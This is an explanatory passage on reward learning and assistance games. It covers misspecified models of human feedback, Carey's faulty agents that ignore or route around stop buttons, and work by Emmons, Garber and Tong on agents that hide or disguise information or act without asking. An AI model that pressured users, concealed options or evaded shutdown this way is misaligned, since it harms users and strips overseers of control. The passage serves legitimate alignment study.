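For most of the booking example, the agent has known exactly how reliable each kind of answer is. It knew that a plain answer is right 90 per cent of the time, and that an answer given under irresistible pressure carries no information. In practice, designers have to supply these figures, and they can get them wrong. A prior or an observation model is misspecified if it doesn't match how the world and the human work. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't protect against misspecification, because it fixes only the average that the agent calculates with its own observation model.

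The rewards are still 10 for the seaside and 4 for the mountains, and the traveller is equally likely to want either. Suppose the agent believes pressed answers are 90 per cent accurate, like plain ones, when in fact every traveller it presses says "seaside".

| If the agent presses | What the agent expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she says "seaside" | 50% | 100% |
| Average posterior for the sea | 50% | 90% |
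| True reward | 6.3 | 5 |

The agent gives equal weight to its two possible posteriors, 90 and 10 per cent. An observer who knows how people respond to pressure gives all the weight to 90 per cent and so, unlike the agent, can predict which way the agent's belief will move.

The agent values pressing and asking equally, at 6.3, so it chooses whichever is easier. If a plain question uses up 0.1 of the traveller's time and pressing uses up 0.05, the agent presses, without intending to manipulate. This saves 0.05 but loses 1.3, and the agent never detects the loss because after each "seaside" it calculates that the booking is worth 9.

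A slightly different error would make the agent prefer to press travellers. Pressed travellers answer quickly and never contradict themselves, so designers who judge reliability by consistency would rate their answers as perfectly accurate. The agent would then value pressing at 7 and accept up to 0.7 in extra costs to do it. An agent with many wordings to choose from picks the one its model rates highest, so it is more likely to pick a wording that the model overrates.

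### Armstrong's drug example

Armstrong and Shah debated a more disturbing case. A person who has never taken heroin says she doesn't want any, but if someone forces her to take it, she will ask for more. An AI whose designers assumed that people are Boltzmann-rational treats her request as evidence that she likes heroin, so it can satisfy her preferences, as it understands them, by getting her addicted.

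Shah thinks an agent with a wrong model of human feedback would be learning incorrectly rather than rigging its learning. For example, it might give a person some heroin to find out whether she likes it, take her request for more as evidence that she does, and keep supplying her. Armstrong replied that this distinction becomes less clear once the agent can predict her response. If the agent already knows she would ask for more, and its model counts asking as liking, it would see drugging her as an efficient way to give her what she wants.

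In an assistance game the reward stays fixed, so the agent has to explain her refusal and her later requests with a single reward. This delays the error but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the agent starts out 99 per cent sure that heroin is bad for her by her own standards, and treats everything she says as an independent report that is right 90 per cent of the time. Her refusal raises the odds that heroin is bad for her from 99 to 1 to 891 to 1. Four requests for more then shift the odds to about 7 to 1 that it is good for her. An agent that starts out this doubtful about heroin would have little reason to give her the first dose, but it would reach the same conclusion about painkillers if she became addicted to them after an operation.

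Armstrong also argued that Bayesian reasoning can make matters worse. A cruder rule could discard whatever a person says after someone has forced a drug on her, but a Bayesian agent has to account for everything it knows about her, including how she would behave if drugged, even if nobody ever drugs her. If it must also assume that she knows her own reward, it may infer a contorted reward in which she wants no heroin if someone asks her first but wants it if someone forces it on her first. An agent that believes this has a reason to force heroin on her.

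The person who ends up addicted is no better off because the agent was mistaken rather than scheming, and neither are the travellers who wanted the mountains. But the difference helps predict how often the harm will occur. The planner with the literal learning rule valued pressing at 10 and asking at 7, so it would have accepted a penalty of up to 3 to press. The agent that merely assumes pressed answers are as good as plain ones will accept no penalty, so it does harm only where pressing is easier. Its designers can also fix it by correcting the observation model, if they discover that the model is wrong.

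### Why experience may not correct the error

Everitt and colleagues point out that a direct learner can't discover that its observation model, its model of human feedback, is wrong, because it never observes the true reward. It can't compare what people said with what they wanted, so it can't learn the observation model from data within its own model, and the designers have to specify it.

A long run of travellers seems to offer a check. The agent expects half of those it presses to say "mountains". If twenty in a row say "seaside", which by its model has a chance of about one in a million, something must be wrong. But the agent still has to work out what. Suppose it also knows that half of all travellers say "seaside" in reply to a plain question. At least two explanations fit:

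| | Half of travellers want the sea | All travellers want the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | Right 90% of the time | No better than a coin toss, perhaps because people are shy |
| Pressed answers | Forced, and worthless | Accurate, because pressure overcomes shyness |
| Predicted share saying "seaside" when asked plainly | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted share saying "seaside" when pressed | 100% | 100% |

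More answers of the same two kinds will never separate these explanations. The designers could ask travellers after the holiday whether they enjoyed it, but their answers would also be feedback with its own observation model, and the agent could pressure the travellers then too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a general result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can recover both a person's reward and the way she acts on it from a single set of data just by preferring the simplest combination of the two.

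The usual observation model doesn't cover tampering. Everitt and colleagues note that designers can derive the likelihood by assuming a Boltzmann-rational user, but that corrupted feedback need not come from such a user. In the booking case, a traveller who wants the mountains says "seaside" every time under pressure, and no value of β fits this. The model predicts that she says "seaside" half the time when β is 0, and less often when β is higher.

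The counterfactual repair, which bases the agent's goal on what people would have said under a safe default policy, avoids this problem. An agent can learn from experience how people answer a plain question, because it can observe their answers, though not their wishes. This works only if people form their answers in the same way whether or not the agent is influencing them.

Making the agent uncertain about the observation model as well as the reward helps. If the agent gives a 20 per cent probability to pressure forcing the answer, it values pressing at 0.8 × 6.3 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.04, and asks plainly unless pressing saves more than 0.26. In the example above, where pressing saved 0.05, a probability of 4 per cent would have been enough to make the agent ask plainly. But the designers must think of pressure, and every other way the agent might distort an answer, and include each in the agent's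 hypotheses.

### How much error reward inference tolerates

No observation model is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Most of the theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers the reward they are pursuing. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard models are robust to when the system has unlimited data.

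How much error is tolerable depends on the model of human feedback and on what the designers need from it. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates no error. If the designers only need to identify the best actions, the Boltzmann model works for any person who takes every action sometimes and the best actions more often than the others. If they need to rank all policies correctly, the only error it tolerates is a wrong value of β.

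All the standard models also depend on assumptions about how heavily the person discounts the future and what she can achieve by acting. Suppose a traveller takes a modest room this weekend instead of a better one in eight weeks. If the agent assumes that she discounts by 5 per cent a week, it infers that the modest room is worth at least 66 per cent as much to her as the better one. If she really discounts by 10 per cent a week, the agent has mistaken some of her impatience for a liking for the modest room, because her choice shows only that it is worth at least 43 per cent as much.

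Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. In their 2022 paper, they had presumed that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they point in opposite directions. However small the error in the discount rate, there is some true reward for which the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away, a distance they describe as very large. They prove the same for errors about how the world responds to actions.

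They also find that slight changes in observed behaviour can produce almost any error in the inferred reward. The simplest case is a traveller who is nearly indifferent between the sea and the mountains. If β is 0.2 and the sea is worth 0.01 more to her than the mountains, she picks the sea 50.05 per cent of the time. If it is worth 0.01 less, she picks it 49.95 per cent of the time, so a shift of a tenth of a percentage point reverses the preference the agent infers.

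Reversing a preference this weak does her little harm, but Skalse and Abate's distance ignores how strong a preference is and counts the reversal as the largest possible error. Their theorems establish that the standard models have no general guarantee, but not how often people's actual preferences fall among the bad cases. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might rule out some of those cases by restricting which rewards the system considers, though doing so safely requires knowing that the remaining rewards include the true one.

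### Choices the person never had

A person's choice is informative only relative to the options she was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about those options. In its example, a supermarket stocks two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, because it has flashy packaging, and buys it. The robot assumes she saw both and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

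Pressure can work in the same way. If the assistant words its question so that the traveller doesn't think of the mountains, the seaside is the only option she considers, and the Boltzmann formula gives "seaside" a probability of 1 whatever she wants. An agent that assumes she considered both options will wrongly treat her answer as evidence that she prefers the seaside.

Freedman and colleagues used simulated humans on grids containing lava, a goal and a reward or penalty for each step. They tested five kinds of mismatch between the options the human had and the options the robot assumed, comparing the mistaken robot with one that knew the true options. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the error usually wasn't large enough to change the robot's route. Some errors helped. The gains and losses cancelled exactly when the human would have made the same choice from the true and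 assumed sets of options, and each pair of sets was equally likely to occur with the two swapped.

One category had a much higher average loss than the rest, at 2.06 compared with 0.23 for the next worst. In this category, the human lacks the best option and has some bad options that the agent doesn't know about. Suppose a traveller who wants a cheap, quiet room can find only two noisy ones, at 200 and 190 a night, and takes the one at 190. The agent doesn't know about the room at 200, and thinks she could also have had a noisy room or a quiet one at 100. Because she seems to have passed up cheaper and quieter rooms, the agent infers that she likes noise and high prices, the opposite of what she wants.

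The average of 2.06 comes from only 24 trials, and the largest loss, 24.7, makes up about half the total, so the average is better evidence that extreme errors can happen than of the typical size of errors. Freedman and colleagues recommend that designers err towards assuming that people had many options, since this makes the worst category less likely. However, the robot in the peanut example went wrong because it assumed the person had one more option than they did.

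### Testing the model before relying on it

If designers can't guarantee a correct model, the agent could look for signs that its model is wrong and obey people in the meantime. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this. The robot receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. Because it learns from all the orders so far, it can sometimes tell that the latest one is a mistake. If its model is correct, the optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys.

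When the agent's model is wrong, the result depends on the error. Milli and colleagues find that a robot using maximum likelihood, which picks the reward that makes the human's orders most probable and ignores the prior, acts the same way whatever β its designers assume. The optimal Bayesian robot's actions do depend on β, which determines how much weight it gives her orders relative to its prior. The booking agent has the same weakness. If it believes that plain answers are 70 per cent accurate when they are really 90 per cent accurate, it books the seaside whatever she says and earns 5. An agent that booked what she asked for would earn 6.3, but it would also follow a forced answer, so this kind of robustness gives no protection against pressure.

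Errors about what people care about are more serious. Milli and colleagues simulated a human whose reward depended on ten features of each action. When the robot's model left out some of these features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the true model, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

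An agent can sometimes detect that its model is missing a feature when a person gives an order that no reward in the model explains. Suppose an agent thinks that a traveller cares only about price and either likes or dislikes high prices to some degree. She tells the agent to book the middle-priced of three rooms because it is the only one with a lift. If she cared only about price, she would choose the most expensive room if she liked high prices and the cheapest if she disliked them, so the agent can infer from her order that its model is incomplete.

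The robot in the simulation obeyed its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it inferred a reward from that order alone and checked whether that reward would have led it to take the ordered action. If too many orders failed this check, it obeyed every later order. This robot earned more reward than one without the check when its model was missing features, and just as much when none were missing.

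The check finds answers that no reward in the model can explain. It would miss the error in the booking case, because a traveller who loves the sea would say "Seaside".

Carey describes another case, in which a human repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but a software error makes the robot treat them as the same action. When the robot acts on its own, it always carries out the worse one. It predicts her orders perfectly during the trial period, so it passes its own test and then takes the worse action indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

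### Carey's faulty agents

Carey examines how such errors affect the off-switch result. In his basic game, the agent has a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or -50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's value and can recommend an action. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error that leads the agent to believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The agent doesn't know that its reward function might contain an error.

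The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In half of those cases, or 5 per cent of all cases, the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95 per cent of cases add at most 1.45, so even at best the human loses about 1 on average by playing.

Carey then lets the human order the agent to stop before the damage occurs, and stopping is worth 0. Both a correctly programmed agent and the faulty one would treat this order as evidence about the risky action. But the faulty agent believes that continuing is worth at least 2 in either case, so the order gives it no reason to stop.

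| How the designers handle the stop order | What the faulty agent does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | Carries on | Negative |
| They hard-code obedience | Stops when ordered | 1.45 |
| They hard-code obedience, but the agent can route around the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
| They also add a large reward for stopping | Stops, but so does a correctly programmed agent | 0 |

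For the second row, Carey gives the example of a human who always recommends the safe action and then orders a stop if the agent ignores her. The human gets 1 from a correct agent and 0 from a faulty one, which averages 0.9. She does better by recommending the risky action whenever it is worth 2 and letting it go ahead. She then gets 2 from either agent in those cases, and her average rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. In the third row, the faulty agent avoids any state in which the human could stop it. Carey also tries giving the agent a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have got by continuing. The agent then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would lower its reward even slightly, and avoids the button if doing so would raise its reward even slightly, for example by providing spare parts from the shutdown equipment.

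The figures in these games are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often programmers make sign errors of this kind. A defender of the off-switch result can also reasonably object that Carey's agent is certain of something it should doubt. Suppose the faulty agent allows for a sign error and thinks the human orders a stop by mistake one time in 200. It will then obey the order if it puts the probability of a sign error above about 0.6 per cent. An agent that used the true figure of 10 per cent would therefore obey.

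Carey answers that this remedy requires uncertainty about everything that could matter. No system can reason over all possible worlds and rewards, so designers will rely on approximations, and any error the approximations don't account for can disable the switch. Designers want a shutdown button for when their other precautions have failed. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that works despite errors in the prior or the reward, with code that engineers could verify. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module. He thinks such a system could exist within the assistance-game framework, but he doesn't construct one.

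### People who misunderstand the task

Designers can also wrongly assume that people understand the situation they are judging. Standard reward learning assumes that the person and the system agree on what each action will lead to. If users avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, the system may infer that they prefer the longer route. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested whether people's beliefs about a task affect their feedback in this way.

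The experimenters ran a randomised trial with 211 people, nearly all of them affiliated with Arizona State University. Participants helped a character called Elfie plan routes across small grids to a cookie while avoiding holes. The goal and the holes stayed the same throughout, so the experimenters could treat the participants' reward as fixed. A random half of the participants saw grassy ground, and the other half saw ice. The experimenters then told a random half of each group that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were completely safe. They told the rest that the ground was so slippery that Elfie could fall in.

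Participants next rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better position, and placing obstacles that interrupted a route and forced Elfie to plan again. The obstacles were a variation on the off switch. Participants never saw Elfie move, so nothing that happened on the grid could change their minds. The experimenters measured whether each kind of feedback was closer to the best routes for stable ground or for slippery ground.

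The instructions changed what people believed, and those beliefs predicted their feedback. By changing people's beliefs about slipping, the safe instruction shifted feedback towards the edge by 0.59 standard deviations on grass (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on ice (0.15 to 0.55). Shaheen and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections or an off switch would not remove the problem.

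Beliefs about slipping account for only part of the change. The instructions shifted feedback by a further 0.48 standard deviations on grass and 0.66 on ice, in ways the slip ratings didn't capture. Some participants may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted, although the wording described the ground and gave no advice about routes. The experimenters randomized the instructions but not the beliefs, so the evidence that the instructions changed feedback is stronger than the evidence about how much of the change came through beliefs.

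The task was simple and the instructions were blunt, while real misunderstandings may be subtler. No system learned a reward from the participants' feedback, so the trial doesn't measure how badly such a system would have gone wrong. It shows that a few sentences about risk can change all three kinds of feedback while the goal stays the same. The booking assistant that calls the mountain road dangerous relies on the same effect. If its observation model assumes that the traveller knows the road is safe, it will mistake her fear of the road for a preference for the sea.

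Shaheen and colleagues accept that people may correct their beliefs by watching an agent act, but doubt that this fully solves the problem. A cautious user may stop the agent whenever it approaches the shortcut, so neither learns that the shortcut was safe.

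## When the human sees less than the agent

An agent that models a person correctly and shares her goals can still have a reason to limit what she sees if each of them knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the traveller knows what kind of holiday she wants, and the booking assistant knows which hotels have building work next door. If the assistant can't message her, it may serve her best by leaving the noisy hotels off the list it shows her, although she then knows less about what is available.

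CIRL and the original off-switch game both assume that the human knows everything the agent knows about the world. Emmons and colleagues drop that assumption in their partially observable assistance games. As in any assistance game, only the human knows the shared reward function, but here neither player necessarily sees the state of the world. After each step, each player receives a private observation that depends on the new state and on what both players did, so the agent can affect what the human sees. A pair of policies, one for each player, is optimal if no other pair earns more reward on average.

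### Judging an action and judging a policy

One observation is less informative than another if anyone who had the second could produce the first from it without knowing the state of the world. For example, a temperature rounded to the nearest ten degrees is less informative than the exact reading, because anyone with the exact reading could round it. Observation interference means choosing the less informative of two actions that have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. This definition excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as when an agent reports less because it is doing something more useful.

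This definition judges each action by itself. Emmons and colleagues also define interference for a whole policy, assuming the human knows the policy. In one of their examples, a display shows a random number between -20 and 0 if it is cold outside, and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. The agent has better information about the weather and can overwrite the display with its own estimate in degrees. Each overwrite destroys the original signal, so it counts as interference at the level of actions. But a human who knows that the agent always displays its estimate can learn more from the new number than from the old one, so the policy need not count as interference.

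An agent can also interfere by doing nothing. For example, an agent may know that a door is locked and be able to show the human this by trying the handle in front of her. If it doesn't, even though trying the handle has no downside, she knows less than she would have, although the world is the same either way.

### Passing on what the agent knows

An agent with no private information never needs to interfere with the observations of a human who plays optimally. Suppose an agent installs software on a remote machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and -2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth -0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the agent switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5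 on average. The optimal agent therefore reveals its own errors, whereas Lang and others showed earlier that training on human ratings can reward an agent for hiding them.

Emmons and colleagues prove that in every game where the human can work out everything the agent observes, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference by the agent. If the agent interferes in an optimal pair, it can take the more informative action instead. The human can then reduce the new observation to the less informative one and act as she would have done before, so the pair earns the same reward.

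The argument fails when the agent knows something the human doesn't. Suppose a programmer asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those work with the rest of her software. The agent can see which ones work, but it can only remove entries from the list. She then installs a version from the list, which is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If four versions are available and two of them work, she has an even chance of picking one that works when the agent leaves the list alone. If the agent removes the two that don't work, she succeeds every time.

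The agent has 1,024 ways to edit the list, and all but one interfere. Every optimal pair of policies uses some of these interfering actions. The programmer can take the list at face value and still succeed, without having to suspect anything or decode a hidden message.

The same behaviour is not interference at the level of policies. If the human knows that the agent removes exactly the versions that don't work, she learns from the shortened list which ones do, which she couldn't have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's policy doesn't interfere. This is the two-player counterpart of Good's theorem about free information.

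They also prove that the agent doesn't need interfering actions if it can send the human unlimited free messages. It could show the programmer the whole list and tell her which versions work. But they doubt that messages would always be enough in practice, because reading them takes time and effort, and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other.

### Finding out what she wants

The human has private information too, and an agent may interfere to learn it. In another example, a user picks one of two nodes (machines in a computing cluster) to run a job. Each node uses either graphics chips or ordinary processors, and the processors come in two makes. She cares a lot about the type of node and a little about the make of processor. The agent knows neither preference, but it will later have to choose between a graphics node and a processor node for her.

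Suppose both nodes available today are processor nodes of different makes. The make she prefers is worth 1 to her, and the right type of node later is worth 10. If the agent shows her the true choice, she picks her preferred make and gets 1, but the agent learns nothing about the type of node she wants. If she is equally likely to want either type, its later guess is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. The agent can instead disguise one of today's nodes as a graphics node. Her choice then reveals which type she wants, so the later decision is worth 10. She now has only an even chance of getting the make she prefers today, which is worth 0.5 on average, for a total of 10.5.

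This is interference at both levels. An optimal pair without interference exists, but it requires her to use today's choice as a code, for example by taking the left-hand node if she wants graphics chips, regardless of which make she prefers. People are unlikely to do this without agreeing on it beforehand. Letting the agent send her messages doesn't remove its motive to interfere, because she still has no natural way to reply. The motive disappears when messages are free in both directions.

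Showing someone a machine that doesn't exist is much closer to lying than shortening a list is. Emmons and colleagues explain that they have in mind an agent with many decisions to make, which would wear the user out if it asked her about each one. But if the agent in this example asks her once which type she wants and shows her the true nodes, she gets 1 today and 10 later, for a total of 11 minus the burden of answering. That is better than the disguise as long as the burden is below 0.5.

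### Sparing her a hard choice

In both examples so far, the human chooses without error. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the agent may have a reason to interfere even when neither side has private information. Suppose she chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She would learn which setting is better and by how much if she read the full manual. If she read a short summary instead, she would learn only which is better, so she would value the better setting at the average, 4.

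If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the summary is better for her. After reading the manual, she picks a setting worth 7 over one worth 0 about 99.9 per cent of the time, but a setting worth 1 over one worth 0 only 73 per cent of the time. After reading the summary, she picks the better setting 98 per cent of the time in either case.

| β | Average reward with the full manual | Average reward with the summary |
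|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

When she is less reliable, the manual becomes the better choice. With β at 0.5 she makes many mistakes, but knowing that a setting is worth 7 helps her make fewer where they matter most. Emmons and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, extra information never hurts a Boltzmann-rational person if β is small enough, a result they call counterintuitive.

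Emmons and colleagues introduce the example by suggesting that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The summary does better at β = 1 because people choose less carefully under the Boltzmann formula when they know that little is at stake, and the gain is less than 2 per cent. Whether real people choose better with less information would have to be tested in experiments with human subjects, which Emmons and colleagues leave to future work.

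### How much to hide

In most real cases, an agent that hides something from the human conveys some of what it knows but also deprives her of information. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off with a choice among five products and ran 30,000 trials for each setting. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first attribute of every product the agent hasn't hidden. The agent sees the second attribute of some products and hides the ones that look worst to it. The human then uses only what she sees to choose among the remaining products, following the Boltzmann formula.

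In the simulation, when the human chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the agent did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her. As her choices became more reliable, it did best by hiding fewer. The agent also gained more from hiding products when it could see more of their second attributes. If it saw none, it did worse with each product it hid.

The extreme cases have exact values, which show how large these effects are:

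| How the human chooses | Second attributes the agent sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Always the best first attribute | 0 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Always the best first attribute | 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Always the best first attribute | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

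An agent that sees the second attribute of all five products can raise the average from 1.33 to 1.42 by hiding two or three products from a reliable chooser. If it could tell her all five numbers instead, she would pick the product with the highest total and raise the average further, to about 1.48.

The manual example and the simulation seem to give opposite results for an unreliable person. A low β favours telling her more in the manual example but hiding more from her in the simulation. The results differ because hiding a product removes an option she might have picked by mistake, whereas withholding the manual leaves her with the same two settings.

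### An off switch when both sides have secrets

An agent that knows more than the human can also act on its knowledge without asking her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player a private observation. It otherwise keeps the rules of the original game, with a perfectly rational human and no penalty for asking her.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The agent doesn't, but it has checked the deletion code and knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

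| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth -1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is (-1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 - 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4, and every other pair of policies has a lower average. So the agent bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it has the right goals and the user is rational, and the code fails in half of those cases.

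Garber and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, because that player can then make every decision. In the original off-switch game that player is the human, so the agent can always defer. The agent can also always defer if it can tell her everything it has observed. If it could tell her which code it has, she would approve only the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth 2.

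Informing the human better, letting the agent know less, or giving it some way to talk to her can make the agent defer less, even though each seems like a way for designers to make it defer more. Garber and colleagues construct a game for each change in which this happens.

Informing the human can backfire. Suppose, for example, that there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

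| Value of running the code | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | -5 |
| Version 1.1 | -2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, where running the code is worth -0.75 on average, and agrees on 2.0. The agent then does best by always asking, which is worth 1. If she sees the full number, she refuses only on 1.0. That is right for code B on every version, but she would refuse code A on 1.0, where it gains 1, and approve it on 1.1, where it loses 2. The agent therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. This policy is worth 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always asking.

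Knowing less can also lead an agent to ask the human less often. In another game, an assistant offers to fix a programmer's bugs. A novice always benefits. An expert gains 2 if there are many bugs, but loses 1 if there are some and 4 if there are few. An assistant that can tell these three cases apart asks first if there are few or some bugs, and goes ahead without asking if there are many. If it can't tell some from many, it goes ahead in both cases, because the expert's possible gain of 2 outweighs her possible loss of 1.

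In an example with limited communication, the agent sees one of three situations, two of them rare. If it can't send any messages, it does best by always asking the human. If it can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell the human which of the rare situations it sees. Asking in the common situation as well would make one of the messages ambiguous, so it acts without asking there. With three messages, it can report everything it sees, and it can go back to always asking.

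| Change | How often the agent asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The human sees the full version number | Falls from 100% to 50% | Rises from 1 to 1.33 |
| The agent can't tell some bugs from many | Falls from 67% to 33% | Falls from 1.83 to 1.67 |
| The agent can choose between two messages, and each rare situation has a probability of 1% | Falls from 100% to 2% | Rises from 7.5 to 9.75 |

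Garber and colleagues prove that, with optimal play, giving either player better information or more messages never lowers the average payoff. It can, however, make the agent ask more or less often. What the players know determines the combinations of circumstances in which they can arrange for the action to go ahead, and the best arrangement available may involve more questions or fewer. Garber and colleagues built these games to prove that the reversals are possible, and they leave open how often such cases arise in the real world.

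### When she ignores what the question reveals

To play optimally, the human may have to know when the agent would have acted without asking, and infer from its question that this is not such a case. Experiments on simpler games suggest that people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who decides only from her own observation and ignores the agent's decision to ask. The games about version numbers and bugs have the same results with this human.

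For such a human, however, better information can lower the payoff. In one game she faces situation 1, 2 or 3, and the agent sees A or B, with all six combinations equally likely. The action is worth 1 in situation 1 and -4 in situation 3. In situation 2 it is worth 2 if the agent sees A and -3 if it sees B. Suppose she can recognise only situation 3. She then approves the action in the other two, so the agent asks her when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the average payoff is 1/2. If she can also tell situations 1 and 2 apart, she refuses in situation 2, where the action is worth -1/2 on average, and the average payoff falls to 1/3. An agent that could choose what she sees would keep her from telling them apart, so the motive to interfere with her information can coincide with the motive to manage the off switch.

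*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a more damaging failure of the same kind. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its operator thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that this is safe, with a value to her of 430, and a 30 per cent chance that the shelf gives way, with a value of -840. The expected value is 49, so she would let the robot go ahead without checking. The robot's sensors have detected a broken bracket, but asking her a question carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her mind if she ignores what the question implies. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the shelf gives way.

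If the operator and the robot both understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it as soon as it asked. Tong calculates that this understanding is worth 96 on average compared with never asking, even though the robot thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that she has the priorities described above. The operator may also learn when the robot asks over repeated rounds, by seeing what happens after it asks and after it doesn't. Here the robot's silence harms the person whose reward it shares, and its uncertainty about her preferences doesn't prevent this.

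Nayebi avoids these reversals by ranking deference above usefulness, so that the agent waits for the human whatever either of them knows. In the file-deletion game, an agent that always waits and can't communicate earns 1 instead of 7/4. But Nayebi's agent can also send messages, which must be true. If it tells the user which code it has, waiting is worth 2, more than the best policy without messages. A truthful agent can still leave things out, though, such as some of the entries in a list of CUDA versions.

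### Telling help from concealment

In all these models, the agent withholds information or skips a question because doing so raises the human's own reward. An observer would see only the shortened list, the disguised machine or the code that ran without permission, and not the reason for it. A booking assistant that earns commission would also remove hotels from its list, and the result could sometimes be identical to the list from an assistant that was sparing its user the building work.

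Emmons and colleagues prove that the user's beliefs can stay calibrated despite the interference if she knows the agent's policy. In the cluster example, if all combinations of nodes are equally likely, she would know that the graphics node on her screen is real only half the time. If the agent's policy changes from one round to the next, she needs to know its starting policy and the rule for changing it.

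A user of a commercial assistant rarely knows either. The result still holds if she has only a probability distribution over possible policies, provided that distribution is calibrated. Suppose half of all CUDA versions work with her software. She is 80 per cent sure that the assistant removes exactly those that don't, and thinks that otherwise it removes versions at random. She should then be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 per cent sure that a listed version works. If the assistant in fact removes versions at random, the true figure is 50 per cent, and she couldn't discover her mistake from the list. She can be this wrong about the agent even if the agent's model of her is perfect.

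The agent also serves only the interests that the shared payoff includes. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so the best policy in their game isn't always desirable. The user whose files the agent deleted without asking may have wanted a say as well as a good result. *The Oversight Game*, a 2025 paper on balancing an agent's safety and autonomy, describes their work as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. That is accurate if "aligned" means sharing this payoff, which may not include everything the human wants.

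The theorems about communication suggest that an agent that can easily explain itself has little need to withhold information silently for the user's benefit, so its silent omissions need another explanation. Emmons and colleagues note that current assistants already search the web and show users only summaries, and that people will be able to directly check less and less as these systems take on longer tasks. They suggest that designers make interference visible and let users override it. The CUDA assistant could add a line saying that it has hidden two incompatible versions, with a link to the full list. The programmer could read that line in a second and test the claim by trying to install one of the hidden versions.

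## When feedback is also an act, or changes what people want

An assistant that hides an option from a person influences her decision, and that decision can be an act as well as evidence of what she wants. When a traveller cancels a room, her assistant learns that she probably didn't want it, and she no longer has the room. Similarly, when a person presses an AI agent's off switch, she gives it evidence about what she wants and also turns it off.

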